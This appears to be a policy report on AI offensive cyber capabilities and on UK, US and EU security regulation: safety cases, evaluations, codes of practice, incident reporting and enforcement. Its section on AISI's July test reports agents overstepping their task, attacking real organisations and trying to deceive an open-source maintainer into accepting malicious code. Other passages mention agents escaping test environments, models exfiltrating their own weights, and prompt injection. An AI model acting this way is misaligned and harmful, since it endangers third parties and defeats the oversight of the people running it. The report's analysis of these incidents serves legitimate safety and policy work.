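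A test also cannot show how much harm a release would cause, because that depends on who gets access, what they want, whether the safeguards hold and how well the victims have protected themselves. Companies can also treat models with similar scores very differently. Sceptics quoted in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet Anthropic had considered its own model too dangerous for general release. Officials cannot tell from the scores alone which company judged the risk correctly. They would need evidence from real attacks, which "The Last Ones" does not provide.

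### The argument from inability

When models were weaker, developers could justify releasing them by arguing that they lacked the hacking ability to cause much harm that way. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) sets out how to make this argument properly. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AISI published the template in November 2024, when the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks.

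To make an argument of this kind, the developer identifies the attacks that would do serious damage and the skills they require, then chooses tests that stand in for those skills. The developer then shows that the model fails the tests even when capable testers try hard to make it succeed, and concludes that the model would not add much to what attackers can already do. Any of these steps can be wrong. For example, the developer may have overlooked a kind of attack, or the tests may be harder than the real attack, so that a dangerous model fails them.

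Growing capability breaks the argument more directly, because the model no longer fails. No developer could now plausibly argue that GPT-6.2 Astra lacks serious hacking ability, so the case for releasing such a model has to rest on safeguards, limits on access or the strength of the defenders. Those claims are harder to establish, because a safeguard has to withstand people who are actively trying to get round it, while real inability protects everyone whatever the user tries.

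Open-weight developers are in a more difficult position because users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. Their only remaining technical argument may be that the model is unable to carry out attacks, and that argument is becoming weaker. In July, Kimi K3's developer could still claim that the model had not achieved arbitrary code execution in 41 tasks, but not that it was unable to attack a network. In another study, AISI found that the leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. An argument based on inability may therefore hold for one open-weight model but fail for its successor later the same year.

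Even where a developer can still argue that a model is incapable of an attack, the argument needs a margin for error. Claude Opus 4.6 never completed "The Last Ones" in ten attempts, but the confidence interval includes success rates of up to 31%. To demonstrate inability, a developer would need many more failed attempts, with generous budgets and good tools, and would have to repeat the work for each new version of the model.

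### When AISI's own test went wrong

Testing models for dangerous abilities requires giving them freedom to use those abilities, and in July 2026 AISI gave them too much freedom. The institute had run seven models a total of 122 times to compare an old cyber range with a new one. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, says that in ten of the runs AI agents went beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet.

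AISI counted 19 such actions over four days, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, and the investigation found no resulting real-world harm. But AISI admitted that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases, and that avoiding it had depended on people being alert.

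AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. They had not broken out of their test environment, unlike the agents in some incidents that developers reported around the same time. The institute had also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. It had not told the agents what they must not do online, because it had not thought such instructions necessary for models trained to behave well. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. This explains only part of the behaviour, because agents that had what they needed to solve the task sometimes acted in the same way.

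Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included unauthorised actions, compared with one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures do not give a reliable rate for either model. Some agents used what earlier ones had left online, so the runs were not independent and the usual confidence intervals would be misleading. Most of the actions also came from a single sustained effort by one agent.

It was also unclear whether the agents knew that their targets were real, and AISI's August analysis found mixed evidence. An agent that believed the whole exercise was fictional would be less worrying than one that knowingly deceived a real person. In October, AISI published a further study of why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack on the open-source project.

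AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before resuming them. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reported on 1 October that all three were in place. AISI had tightened its control of internet access. It had also begun to monitor evaluations as they ran, because only general security monitoring had caught the earlier problem, three days after it began. Finally, it had reassessed the design of the evaluations and their environments. In August, it had promised to check that each task could be solved by the intended route. The NCSC helped with the work.

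The new controls make agents safer to test by limiting their internet access, but a restricted agent may perform worse than an attacker's agent with full access, which would make a dangerous model look weaker than it is. AISI wants to restrict access precisely enough to keep the tests realistic. Until it shows how much the restrictions affect scores, comparisons with results from before July call for some caution.

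AISI described the October changes as a first phase. It had resumed most, but not all, of its evaluations. In August it had also started checking past evaluations for similar behaviour its staff might have missed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was to carry out an independent review, though the two organisations were still settling its scope. That review matters because AISI investigated its own failure, and no regulator was responsible for checking its account.

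## Minimum security standards in the United Kingdom and the United States

A UK government code sets a minimum security baseline for those who build and run AI. Under it, an AI system gets only the access it needs. The government published the code eighteen months before AISI's test agents attacked real people and organisations online. A bill in its final stages in Parliament would set legal duties for likely targets of attack, such as data centres and the companies that run other organisations' computers. In the United States, NIST is adapting its security controls to AI but has so far produced only an outline.

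### The UK code and the European standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary. It applies to AI systems intended for deployment and excludes those that academics build and test only for research. Most of its provisions address three groups: developers, who create or adapt a model or system; system operators, who run one in their own infrastructure or a client's; and data custodians, who control the data it uses. One organisation can belong to all three. A hospital that buys an AI assistant is a system operator, while a company that only resells other people's models is probably outside the code.

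The code's thirteen principles cover a system's life from design to disposal. The code uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but even the requirements bind only organisations that want to claim they follow it.

| Phase | Principles | A requirement | A recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1–4 | Assess the security risks before deciding to create a system | Build in ways for people to oversee the system |
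| Development | 5–9 | Keep an inventory of models, data and other assets | Use independent security testers |
| Deployment | 10 | Give users guidance on the system's limits and likely failures | Help users contain an incident |
| Maintenance | 11–12 | Log what the system and its users do | Analyse the logs for signs of a breach |
| End of life | 13 | Securely delete data and settings when retiring a system | None |

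Because of the split between the last two columns, an operator could meet every requirement without anyone reading the logs it collects. The code also does not specify whom the "independent" testers should be independent of.

The code contains little about the dangers specific to cyber-capable models. Developers have to give "proportionate protections" to model parameters that could be confidential, but the code does not define what is proportionate for a model that can take over a network. This vagueness is understandable, because the code also has to suit simpler systems such as a shop's chatbot. The code also does not require developers to measure how well a model can hack, since its testing provisions are mainly about whether the AI system itself is secure. The EU's AI Act goes further and puts legal security duties on developers of the most powerful models.

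The code does not provide for certification or inspection. An implementation guide gives examples of compliance, according to Hunton's *UK Publishes AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Implementation Guide*, but an organisation would have to show compliance mainly through the records the code requires, such as its inventory, risk assessments and audit trail. Customers may do most of the checking. An organisation that hires an outside AI provider has to carry out due diligence and should make sure the provider follows the code. A hospital, for example, could make this a term of its contract, which would give it a legal claim if the provider did not comply.

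The government also submitted the code to ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, to make it an international standard. ETSI published its version, TS 104 223, in April 2025 with the same 13 principles, and a formal European Standard, EN 304 223, followed. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had promised to update the code to mirror ETSI's version (DSIT, 2025). The standard is still voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it, but a buyer in Germany is more likely to cite a European standard than a British code.

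### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST started from SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, which federal agencies must use for their own systems and many companies use by choice. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, enhancements and extra guidance made by tailoring a standard baseline. An overlay should show an organisation which of its existing controls matter most for a certain kind of system and how to adjust them. A bank that already follows the catalogue would not need a separate rulebook for AI.

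The project covers five activities: adapting and using generative AI, such as a chatbot; using and fine-tuning predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts; running a single AI agent; running several agents together; and developing AI. According to NIST, organisations may use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

Progress has been slow. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and hoped to issue a first public draft early in the fiscal year that began that October. In January it instead released *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline Jan2026* (2026), a sketch of two planned reports, with comments due by 13 February. On 20 October 2026 NIST updated the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, to announce a new name that follows Trump's order on terminology. The January outline was still the latest document on the page, which listed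 no draft for agents or for developers. A shortage of money or staff may be part of the reason, since NIST (2025) described one piece of the work for developers, matching the catalogue to its other AI guidance, as "resources pending".

The order of work also looks unfortunate, because there is still no draft for agents, the systems that can act on other computers. Predictive AI that flags suspicious payments has its own security problems but lacks that ability.

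### One control in both documents

Suppose a water company uses an AI agent to read maintenance reports and order spare parts. The agent does not need access to the pump controls for this work. An attacker could hide an instruction in a report, a trick called prompt injection, and the agent might follow it. The damage would depend largely on what the agent can access.

Under the UK code, the developer and the water company both have to limit the agent's permissions on other systems to what its function requires, and assess the risk of each permission. They also have to secure the models, data and interfaces involved, and the company has to log what the agent does. The developer should do any further building or tuning of the agent in a separate environment with equally narrow access. These rules are sound, but they don't settle some practical questions, such as whether the agent should have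 its own account or use an employee's.

The corresponding control in SP 800-53 is AC-6, least privilege. It limits users, and processes acting on their behalf, to the access their tasks require. Optional enhancements add regular reviews of privileges and a log of every use of powerful functions. An AI agent is a process acting for a user, so the water company could apply AC-6 today. An agent overlay would presumably cover harder cases, such as an agent that works for ten employees with different permissions, or one that hands part of its task to another agent.

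In August 2026, the NCSC urged sandboxing (running an agent in a closed-off environment), human oversight and tight access controls, according to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026). *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) adds that the guidance calls for a separate identity for each agent and a kill switch. Organisations should first decide how much autonomy an agent needs, because one that acts without approval requires stronger controls than one that only makes suggestions.

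The NCSC also advises against relying on the model's built-in safety features. AISI had made roughly that mistake in July, when it thought that models trained to behave well needed no instructions about what to avoid online. The water company is safer if the agent's account cannot open the pump controls, whatever the agent tries. The NCSC plans to replace this interim guidance with a formal version.

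### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The code and the overlays protect organisations that use AI, but attackers can also use AI against organisations that don't. The main British law for those organisations is the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which cover energy, transport, health, drinking water, digital infrastructure and some online services. Operators must take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures and report incidents that significantly disrupt their services. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend these rules to four more groups, which the UK government's *Summary of the Bill* describes.

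| Group | Why it matters | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Medium and large data centres | They hold patient records, emails and financial systems | Ofcom, the communications regulator |
| Medium and large managed service providers | They run other organisations' IT and can enter their systems | The Information Commission |
| Large load controllers | They manage the electricity use of smart appliances and car chargers | The energy department and Ofgem in Great Britain |
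| Designated critical suppliers | Their failure could stop an essential service | Presumably whichever regulator designates them |

The case for including suppliers rests partly on a June 2024 attack on a company that provided pathology services to the National Health Service. The health service had to postpone more than 11,000 appointments and procedures, and the disruption contributed to a patient's death. Managed service providers pose a similar problem on a larger scale, because one break-in can expose every client. The Bill would cover about 1,000 service providers, according to ADS Group's *Updating the UK’s cyber security regulations*. Members of Parliament discussed an amendment that would limit how many customers a provider could serve, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)* (2026).

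Under the Bill, an organisation would have to send its regulator and the NCSC a basic notice within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident, and a fuller report within 72 hours. Both bodies would receive these at the same time. The Bill also covers breaches that could do serious harm but have not yet disrupted anything. Today a hospital does not have to tell its regulator that criminals have entered its systems and are waiting to lock them. The Bill would require this, and the NCSC could then warn other hospitals. The deadline is less helpful to the first victim, because the damage may be done before the first notice is due. Google has seen attackers use AI agents to build and launch a campaign in under six hours.

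Data centres and providers of digital or managed services would also have to tell customers who were likely to have suffered harm. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) points out that a real warning to change a password looks much like a fraudulent one. In a survey for the email company Exclaimer, 46% of UK adults said they had doubted whether a message they received was genuine. Exclaimer sells services to businesses that send such messages, but the problem is real enough. Providers could reduce it by agreeing in advance on a way to verify warnings.

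The maximum fine is now £17 million. For large companies, that can be less than the cost of complying, according to the UK government's *Enforcement* (2025). The Bill would raise the maximum for serious breaches, including failures to protect systems or report incidents, to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The limit for lesser breaches would be £10 million or 2%. A company with a turnover of £1 billion could face a fine of £40 million for a serious breach, although the government intends to define turnover more narrowly in later rules. Companies could appeal to a tribunal.

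As of 5 December 2026, the Bill was not yet law. The House of Commons had considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December. Even after the Bill passes, most of its duties, including the reporting deadlines, will not take effect until ministers have consulted industry and written secondary legislation. The 24-hour rule is unlikely to apply to anyone before the second half of 2027.

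### How AI entered the Bill

The UK government at first resisted mentioning AI in the Bill. When a member of the Commons committee proposed amendments on AI risks, the minister replied that singling out one source of risk would give it undue priority, and called the Bill "technology-agnostic" (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*). That view has some merit, since a hospital that has lost its records needs the same help whether or not an AI was responsible.

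By the autumn ministers had partly changed their minds. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment meant to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Details would again come in secondary legislation. Howse (2026) reported in September, in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, that ministers were also considering whether they should be able to limit the use of AI models that seriously threaten national security.

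Further amendments, from August, would let ministers order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a supplier or to remove equipment already installed. Martin (2026) notes in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that the government could keep the supplier's name secret and would not have to send the supplier a copy of the order. An AI company could presumably be such a supplier. If so, the power would raise some of the same complaints as the US export controls of June, because a company cannot contest an order it has not seen.

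### Patching in hours

Guidance can change faster than law, and the NCSC has used it to urge organisations to act quickly. NCSC's *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* told organisations to prepare for a surge of patches to fix decades of neglected flaws. The agency later blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that can find old weaknesses, and predicted AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC's *Cyber chief*).

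NCSC issued the strongest advice on 1 December, after two OpenAI models had solved AISI's hardest cyber range. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* argues that progress in frontier AI has changed the risk for every organisation. The agency wants IT teams to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* reports that the agency also considers any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, though none of its recommended measures is new.

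Patching within hours is about the right pace if attackers can match Mythos Preview, whose first Firefox exploit took under an hour. An organisation can patch that fast on a web server that updates itself, but not on a hospital scanner that only the manufacturer may alter. For such machines, the advice on limiting exposure to the internet is more useful. An attacker who cannot reach the scanner from the internet has to break into something else first, which gives the hospital a chance to notice.

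### Do basic controls work?

The best British evidence concerns Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, limits on user access and protection against malware. The government has long cited insurance data in which organisations with these controls make 92% fewer claims. This figure probably overstates the scheme's effect, because organisations that seek a certificate are likely to care more about security than those that do not, and might have made fewer claims anyway.

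Jose Such and colleagues avoided that problem in *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (2019) by checking the controls against individual vulnerabilities instead of comparing companies. They found that the controls worked well against remote attackers using ready-made tools, a reasonable description of ordinary criminals at the time. A certificate designed for those attackers may do much less against one whose AI writes a new exploit for each target.

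Evidence on the 2018 regulations is weaker still. Official reviews in 2020 and 2022 found that the rules were raising security standards, though unevenly across sectors, but higher standards do not necessarily mean fewer successful attacks. The government cites a report in which 95% of critical infrastructure organisations had suffered a data breach in 2024. The NCSC handled 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to September 2025, more than twice as many as the year before. These figures make it hard to argue that the existing baseline is enough, though they do not prove that the rules failed, since attacks might have risen even faster without them.

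Fixed lists of security requirements can become outdated. Cyber Essentials has traditionally allowed 14 days to install critical updates, so a company could hold a valid certificate while patching far more slowly than the NCSC now advises. The Bill avoids this problem by requiring "appropriate and proportionate" measures and letting ministers update the details without a new Act. But a flexible duty is harder to follow and enforce, and twelve regulators may interpret it differently. The Bill also provides for a statement of priorities that all of them would have to pursue, which is meant to reduce these differences. A short fixed list still seems better for a small firm with no security specialist, provided that someone revises the deadlines when attackers speed up.

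Cost is the other common objection. The government estimates that the Bill will cost less than £150 million a year, while cyberattacks cost British businesses about £14.7 billion. On those figures, the law would pay for itself if it prevented only about 1% of the losses. However, the totals do not show how the cost would be divided among organisations. Regulators will be able to recover their full costs from the organisations they supervise, and a small company could come under the rules if a regulator designates it a critical supplier.

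The new fines do little to ease that worry. In TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 21* (2026), the minister conceded that a £17 million maximum can look disproportionately large for smaller organisations. The Bill sets the limit at £17 million or 4% of turnover, "whichever is higher", so a small supplier would still face the £17 million maximum. It would have to rely on the regulator's duty to act proportionately, which includes taking account of any attempt to put things right.

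The Bill will not cover most small organisations, so they can choose what security measures to take. The firm fromIT sells help with getting a Cyber Essentials certificate, starting at £595, and the NCSC's guidance is free. The larger, separate expense is paying somebody to carry out the work.

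## The European Union's legal duties

The European Union legally requires much of what Britain and the United States leave to voluntary agreement. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Developers still do most of the testing themselves and do not need official approval before releasing a model. Separate laws cover organisations that are likely targets of attacks and the companies that make their software.

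### Which models the AI Act covers

The Act has no special category for models that can hack. Its strictest duties for model developers apply to general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can handle many tasks, as the models behind chatbots do. It carries systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, because its failure or misuse could then cause damage across the EU.

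The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs. A common estimate of this total is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. By this estimate, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would exceed the threshold with 200 billion parameters (about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations) but fall just short with 100 billion (9 × 10²⁴). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example after a warning from its scientific panel.

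The threshold measures a model's size rather than its hacking skill. It works much like the public screen that De Mooy proposed for the United States, because every developer whose model exceeds it must examine the cyber risk. The duties don't apply to an efficient model below the threshold until the Commission acts, and a narrow tool that only writes exploits might not count as general-purpose.

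The Act applies to foreign developers who place a model on the EU market, whether or not they charge for it, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Act does not exempt open-weight models with systemic risk. But a model supplied only to American partners may never reach the EU market, even if it finds flaws in software that Europeans use.

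In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The best-known change postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those in certain regulated products, because the technical standards were late. The law firm Steptoe points out that the amendment did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. That deadline does not apply to models released in 2026, such as Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6.

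### Four duties and a voluntary code

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55 of the Act requires developers to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the hardware it runs on. Most of the detail is in a code of practice that independent experts wrote and the Commission accepted as a suitable way to show compliance.

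Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must satisfy the Commission by other means. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the one that deals with hacking. Meta and the Chinese developers of Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek are not on the list.

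The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments and names four risks that every signatory has to analyse: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, harmful manipulation and "cyber offence". Cyber offence is the risk that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, which it can do by letting less skilled people attack or by making attacks more damaging. The chapter gives automated flaw-finding and exploit-writing as examples. A signatory cannot skip the analysis of cyber offence by declaring the risk unlikely.

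If the developer of Kestrel, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, had signed the code, it would first write scenarios, such as criminals using the model to shut down hospitals, and then test whether Kestrel could do what each one requires. The testers must be at least as good at getting results from the model as the attackers in the scenario, and they need a version with as few safeguards as possible. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. These rules are meant to avoid the problem AISI had when small token budgets and simple scaffolds lowered the scores in its tests.

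The developer compares the results with capability levels it has defined in advance, adds a safety margin and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the developer must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model until better safeguards reduce the risk. This constrains the developer, but the developer itself sets the levels and judges the risk.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, receives a detailed report by the release date, including the evaluation results and at least five random samples of what the model did in each relevant test. The office may accept the full report up to 15 business days late if it has an interim version and believes the developer is acting in good faith. In that case, officials could receive the complete evidence on Kestrel's hacking capabilities three weeks after its public release.

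### When outsiders have to test

Signatories must also use independent external evaluators, with two exceptions. The code defines independent evaluators as people or organisations that have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and are free to reach their own conclusions. This is stricter than the published terms of the White House accord. But the developer still chooses the evaluator, and the code does not specify how large a fee counts as financial dependence.

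The first exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. For cyber offence, the new model must score at most negligibly higher than the earlier model on up-to-date benchmarks. It must also not enable a materially different kind of attack or have any other known feature that raises the risk. The earlier model must have been on the market before the code appeared in July 2025, or have gone through the full assessment. The exception spares a developer from repeating the assessment for a cheaper version of the same model.

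However, the earlier model may be very good at hacking. Once the developer has judged Kestrel's risk acceptable, it can release later models of equal ability without outside testing. Equal scores are also weak evidence of equal ability when both models pass the test every time, as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did on AISI's hardest range. A developer that relied on such a test could miss a large improvement, so the AI Office should check that the benchmarks are hard enough to reveal one.

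The second exception applies when a developer has searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether to release the model. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so without this exception the rule could delay models for reasons unrelated to their danger. But a developer could offer poor terms and then report that nobody suitable had applied. The developer must justify the absence of an evaluator to the AI Office, which could ask to see the offer.

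Outside testing continues after release. Unless the first exception applies, the developer must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to a version with the fewest safeguards. It must publish its criteria for choosing the evaluators and may not retaliate against those who follow the rules. It normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

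### Protecting the weights

The code also requires developers to protect a model's parameters, often called its weights. Each signatory has to decide which attackers its defences should withstand. At a minimum, these must include insiders and outside criminals with the capability of about ten experienced professionals, several months to work and a budget of up to €1 million. The code does not name foreign intelligence services, but it refers to "other expected threat actors". The developer of a model like Kestrel would presumably have to include intelligence services in that category, since a rival state would have a strong reason to steal the model.

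According to Samwald and colleagues, the developer must keep a register of every device that holds a copy of the model's weights, encrypt the copies and set an alert for attempts to move one to an unmanaged device. It must check the background of staff who could access the weights and limit how fast data can leave through the model's interfaces. The code counts AI models among possible insider threats, so the developer must also run them in closed-off environments to stop them from copying themselves out. The developer may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives.

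These commitments do not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model, because a thief would gain nothing by stealing a model worse than one available for free. But a closed model could be worse than the best open model at most tasks and still be better at writing exploits. The exemption will also cover stronger models as open ones improve. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, as AISI found, the commitments might apply to a frontier model for less than a year.

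### The reporting deadlines

A signatory that learns its model was involved in a serious incident must send the AI Office a first report within a fixed time.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
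| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The Act's definition of a serious incident covers the harms in the other three rows but does not mention break-ins or stolen weights. The code's five-day category fills this gap, so a signatory has to report the theft of its model even if no one has yet been harmed. A developer that has not signed the code could argue that the Act does not require it to report such a theft.

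Suppose criminals get past Kestrel's safeguards and have it write an exploit. On 1 March, they use it to break into a Portuguese water company and lock its control systems. Staff run the pumps by hand until they regain control on 5 March. Kestrel's developer knows none of this, so it has no deadline yet. On 8 March, investigators send the developer fragments of the attackers' code. On 10 March, the developer's staff match the fragments to conversations on one account and suspect that Kestrel was involved. The developer's deadlines run from that day, because the code of practice requires only a reasonable suspicion.

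If the disruption was serious and irreversible, the developer has until 12 March to report it. The water company has recovered, so the developer will probably treat the case as a cybersecurity breach and report by 15 March. Separate deadlines would have applied if somebody had died (20 March) or property had been seriously damaged (25 March). The first report gives the dates, the victim, the chain of events and the developer's response so far. The next update is due by 12 April, four weeks after the first report. If the developer finishes its corrective measures on 30 April, it has 60 days, until 29 June, to send a final report explaining the root cause.

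The two-day deadline may rarely apply, because a disruption must be both serious and irreversible. In draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, the Commission counted an imminent threat to life or public safety as a "serious" disruption, according to the law firm Freshfields. But operators eventually recover from most attacks that lock their computers, and a developer may not know within two days whether the damage is permanent. Dropping the word "irreversible" would bring more urgent cases under the two-day deadline.

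When the reporting period starts matters more than how long it lasts. Kestrel's developer could find the attackers because it kept records of their conversations. The developer of an open-weight model has no such records if people run the model on their own machines, so it might never learn of an attack and never have to report it.

### What the Commission can do

The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

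The European Commission set out the procedure in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July. The Commission's testers can ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and any access the developer's employees have. They can also have the developer switch off logs that would show what they did, so that the test questions stay secret, like those in the NSA's benchmark. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it has to consider any contracts they have had with the developer in the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert it considers biased.

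The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but only if there is an apparent breach of the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage. The effect could resemble that of the American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, except that the developer would know which law it was accused of breaking. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the developer its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply and give access to its file. The developer can then challenge the fine before the EU's courts.

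The July amendment added to these powers. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising AI systems that a provider builds on its own model, such as an OpenAI assistant that runs on an OpenAI model. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the office can also charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a breach continues. For the company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be about €2.7 million a day.

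### The planned investigations

The Commission may soon use its powers against OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents escaped test environments and hacked outside organisations. In October it asked both companies for more information about the breaches, including whether they had affected anyone based in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. As of 6 December, the Commission had confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

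It is unclear whether the Act covers what happened. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the question in October, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about the Act's reach. They disagree largely about Article 2, which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. If the agents ran on unreleased models, the companies can argue that this exclusion covers their tests.

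The Commission has several possible answers. It could argue that an agent breaking into a real company's network counts as "testing in real world conditions", which the exclusion does not cover. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not describe an escape very well. The exclusion also would not apply if a model involved was already on sale in the EU.

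A better argument may concern the companies' risk management rather than the tests themselves. Article 55 requires developers to deal with risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The code that both companies signed also covers the period before release. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, a company that sells a model in the EU has to answer for how it assessed the dangers of building and testing that model. However, Article 55 may not yet apply to an unreleased model, and a voluntary code cannot extend the scope of the Act.

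Timing could be another obstacle, because OpenAI disclosed its breach in July, before the Commission could impose fines. The company might argue that the new penalties cannot apply to earlier conduct, but the Commission could respond that any weakness in OpenAI's risk assessment continued after 2 August.

If the companies win, the Act will have a serious gap, because a model is often at its most dangerous in testing, when it runs without safeguards. But both companies disclosed the incidents themselves, and if the Commission wins, others may be less open if disclosure leads to a fine. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission could further reassure companies by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for a lower penalty.

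### Duties on essential services and software makers

The NIS2 directive sets the EU's minimum security requirements for likely targets of cyberattacks, mainly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, water, health, transport and digital infrastructure. They must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures, including backups, plans for handling incidents, checks on suppliers and, where suitable, a second proof of identity at login. Directors must approve these measures and can be liable if the organisation breaks the rules. For the most important organisations, the maximum fine under national law must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

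Under NIS2, an organisation has 24 hours to send an early warning of a significant incident, 72 hours to send a fuller notification and a further month to send a final report. An incident can be significant because of the harm it could cause, even if it has not yet disrupted anything. The British Cyber Security and Resilience Bill follows much the same pattern. NIS2 depends on national laws to take effect, which is a weakness because most member states missed the October 2024 deadline for passing them. Like the British Bill, NIS2 sets no fixed time for installing patches. A water company could therefore argue that taking two weeks was proportionate, even though models can now write an exploit within hours.

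The Cyber Resilience Act covers companies that make products containing software, from operating systems to smart locks. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available. This duty includes products that were already on sale. Most of the Act's other requirements, such as secure design and security updates throughout a product's support period, start in December 2027. The Act does not cover medical devices, such as hospital scanners, which have their own rules.

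The manufacturer has to report a flaw only if a "malicious actor" has exploited it. Mythos Preview's discovery of thousands of flaws therefore did not by itself trigger the duty. This limit is sensible, since a central list of unpatched flaws would be very valuable to anyone who stole it. It is less clear whether the duty applies when an AI agent escapes from a test and exploits a flaw without any human intending harm. A cautious manufacturer would report the flaw anyway, because a criminal may exploit it next.

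### One attack, several reports

Three organisations would have to file reports after the attack on the Portuguese water company. In the table below, the criminals also steal customer records, so the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies as well. The company discovers the attack and the theft on 1 March. The maker of the flawed software learns of the exploit on 3 March and releases a patch on 10 March.

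| Due by | Who reports | What | Under which law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Water company | Early warning | NIS2 |
| 4 March | Water company | Fuller notification | NIS2 |
| 4 March | Water company | Notice of the stolen records | GDPR |
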